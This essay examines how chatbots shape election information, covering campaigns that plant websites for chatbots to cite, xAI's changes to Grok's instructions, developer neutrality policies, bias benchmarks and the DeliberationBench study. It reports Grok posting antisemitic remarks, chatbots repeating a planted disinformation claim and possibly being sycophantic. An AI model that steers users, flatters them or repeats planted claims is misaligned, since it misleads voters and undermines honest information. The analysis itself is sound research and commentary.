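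### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers by publishing text for it to find. Campaigns and influence operations now write pages for this purpose, a practice called generative engine optimization. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may simply reflect "who worked hardest to get into it".

Getting chatbots to cite a fake campaign website takes little work. Uno TV's *Revelan que la IA citó fuentes erróneas al responder búsquedas* (2026) reports that researchers at Caucus AI, a project that monitors chatbots, set up such sites under real candidates' names. Within 48 hours, chatbots cited one that had cost $12. The project also found that anonymous AI-written voter guides appeared in 7% of ChatGPT's election answers up to August and in 18% in September, almost as often as Wikipedia.

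The wording of a question can also change which sources a chatbot cites. When IFPG asked about attacks on candidates, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, while the shares going to partisan outlets, local news and social media rose. IFPG tested only attacks on Democrats, so the result may not hold for attacks on Republicans. A voter who asks about a rumour may therefore get an answer that draws on the people spreading it.

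In late October, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated an unfounded allegation of sexual misconduct against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. AFP reports that the claim had the hallmarks of a Russian disinformation campaign. When AFP asked again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the chatbots cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft and Google said their systems had updated as better information appeared. This is probably true, but the updates would not have helped people who asked on the first day.

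Chatbots did better on other tests of this kind. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and the monitoring group NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and were surprised by how well they answered. The Brennan Center found that leading chatbots refused to endorse conspiracy theories about voting machines even when researchers challenged them repeatedly.

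### What an owner can change

An owner can influence answers without planting websites, because it controls the instructions that accompany every question. Several public examples in 2025 involved xAI's Grok. In February, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

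On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that required a particular response on a political topic. The company promised stricter reviews and began publishing the instructions.

In July 2025, xAI's published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks on Musk's social network X. xAI apologised, removed that instruction and blamed a faulty update.

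A less shocking change that month was more relevant to trusted advice. When a user asked Grok about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, it named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low fertility rates. *The New York Times* later asked successive versions of Grok a set of political survey questions. It found that by 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, while answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

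Neither answer about Western civilisation is a checkable statement of fact, and a user who first asked on 11 July would have had no sign that the answer had been different the day before. This is a problem for the no-goals version of the objection, because even if Grok has no goals, its owner does and can change the answers for all users overnight. Users would also keep any trust they had built up in the earlier version, because the name and interface stay the same.

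The worst changes to Grok were noticed because they were crude. Publishing its instructions made other changes easier to spot. But a company can also change a model's answers by training it differently, and outsiders would not see that in the published instructions. When several answers are equally defensible, the company might train the model to favor one without breaking any rule about accuracy.

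### Rules that the developers write

Before the midterms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published policies on how their chatbots should answer election questions. Musk's company and Microsoft did not, and Meta's policy didn't mention its chatbot, according to NPR. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) sorts the companies' approaches into four kinds: building in facts from a trusted source, giving a neutral answer, sending the user elsewhere and refusing. For questions about when and where to vote, OpenAI built in information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, while Anthropic had Claude show a banner linking to the nonprofit's voting service.

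A trusted source works well for polling hours because everyone accepts the same answer. No such source exists for judging which candidate has the better childcare plan, so the developers rely on more general rules.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should describe significant views on contested topics fairly and take into account how well the evidence supports each. On moral questions, they should normally give context without taking a side, but say plainly that clear wrongs are wrong. The spec also forbids steering users in pursuit of an agenda, including through "selective emphasis", so OpenAI accepts that an accurate answer can still steer users.

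Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people across political divides. Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, choose neutral words over loaded ones and generally keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. It should also be able to make the best case for a view in terms that people who hold it would accept. This reticence applies where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should report it even if some people don't want to hear it.

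The constitution covers users' independence of thought in more detail than the election policies do. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and does not want to learn programming. Its test for manipulation is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing.

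The disclosure test should catch flattery and false urgency but is less likely to catch an unintended slant. A chatbot that favours repairing the cooperative's building only because of its training text could explain its reasoning honestly without mentioning that cause. OpenAI's rule has a similar gap because it forbids steering in pursuit of an agenda, which doesn't cover accidents of training. Both documents also demand balance, which partly fills these gaps, but they leave it to the model to decide what a balanced answer would contain.

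Both companies' rules also depend on separating facts from values, and voters disagree about where to draw that line. Whether a tariff raised prices is a factual question, but people who agree on the answer may still disagree about whether a voter should hear about prices before or after hearing the number of factory jobs.

### Testing for political bias

OpenAI described its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model checked the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, amplifying the user's charged language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Charged liberal prompts reduced the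 models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to users showed any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 100 were political, for example, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) instead used 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and a language model judged whether the two replies were equally thorough and willing. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. All these models now have successors. Anthropic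 released the test so that others could run it.

Paired requests are good at detecting a model that writes better for one party than for the other, but they can't detect a slant in how it answers questions that take no side. Grok 4 scored 96% on the paired-request test, and a later version of Grok named the Republican in 92% of Convovo's answers. Although the versions differ, a single model could easily produce both results, because the first measures how evenly it helps people who have already picked a side and the second measures which side it picks.

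Outside evaluations have been less favorable. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a benchmark for which the company collected 12,542 answers from four chatbots on subjects from politics to healthcare. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The 90% figure is a poor measure of slant because it counts a wrong date or a citation of a Chinese state newspaper as well as a partisan lean. Forum AI also evaluates models commercially.

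*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) calls for outsiders to track these systems continuously. A single test would not have revealed that ChatGPT stopped citing Democracy Works, or that Grok's answer about Western civilisation changed overnight.

### A government rule on neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two requirements for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to put accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into their answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

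In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both requirements into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents such as a description of the model and its rules for acceptable use. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the requirements.

The exception for judgments that users can see is sensible, because people are more guarded once they know that a chatbot favors one side. But the word "intentionally" leaves out most of the ways an answer can become slanted. A model that absorbed a slant from its training text would comply, and one that learned a slant from users' ratings might too. The order's only example of the dogma it prohibits is also diversity, equity and inclusion, which the president's party opposes. A company that wanted to keep its federal contracts could reasonably conclude that some slants were riskier than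 others.

A future administration could give the opposite example. Any official definition of neutrality has this problem, because the officials who enforce it have a stake in the answers.

### Approximating neutrality

In 2025 Fisher and colleagues, some of whom had run the experiment with liberal and conservative chatbots, published *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It*. They argue that neutrality is impossible because people disagree about what it means, and because bias enters through the training data, the algorithms and the way users interact with a model. A position in the middle of American politics may be well to one side in another country. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so a developer who cannot reach it can still get closer.

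They propose eight techniques, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer avoids openly taking sides, but it withholds information and, as discussed earlier, can also steer people. Presenting several reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. A model can disclose that an answer leans one way, but the user then has to work out how far to correct for it. Society can also rely on systems with different leanings, but this helps only people who consult more than one.

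A developer can likewise reduce steering without eliminating it. An undecided member might be 40 percentage points more likely to vote for repair after reading one version of the cooperative's notice than after reading another. If a rule about balance cuts that gap to 10 points, the rule has helped, even though nobody can prove which notice is neutral.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls as an external standard for a chatbot's influence on opinions. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions competing experts. Pollsters survey the citizens before and after. People who disagree about taxes may still accept this as a fair way to change one's mind, so the direction in which the citizens' opinions move could serve as a benchmark.

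The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four such polls in the United States, on topics including taxes, voting, climate and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models for about ten minutes. Most discussed a set of proposals, while a control group discussed travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual opinions changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political issues and 1.30 on AI policy, and about 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views.

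Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls (p = 0.02 for the political issues and 0.01 for AI policy). The control group showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues regard this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly desirable. It also partly supports the accuracy version of the objection, since people who learn more about a policy might move the same way whoever informs them.

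However, the chatbots did not bring people closer together. Deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but talking with chatbots left it about the same (a change of +0.03, p = 0.71). The overall spread of opinions grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have been more sycophantic than people with opposing views would be, but they did not test this.

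A correlation can also miss steering. Suppose deliberation moved support for four proposals by +1, +0.5, 0 and −0.5 points, and a chatbot moved it by +1.5, +1, +0.5 and 0. The correlation would be perfect, although the chatbot left support half a point higher than deliberation did on every proposal. If all four proposals came from the same party, that extra half point would be a slant in the party's favour.

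The six models had very similar effects on people's opinions, even though users rated the conversations differently. This makes a voter less likely to be swayed by which app she happens to open, but she also gains less from asking a second one. If all the models share a slant with the briefing materials, perhaps because they learned from the same kinds of experts, the benchmark would count that slant as a good result. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose what goes into the briefings, and that no choice is free of bias.

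They also warn developers not to train models to match the polls. A chatbot could lead people to the same opinions by worse means, or give them a better argument than the citizens heard. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll. They recommend examining each large disagreement between a model and a poll, and treating those that would materially benefit the model's developer as especially concerning.
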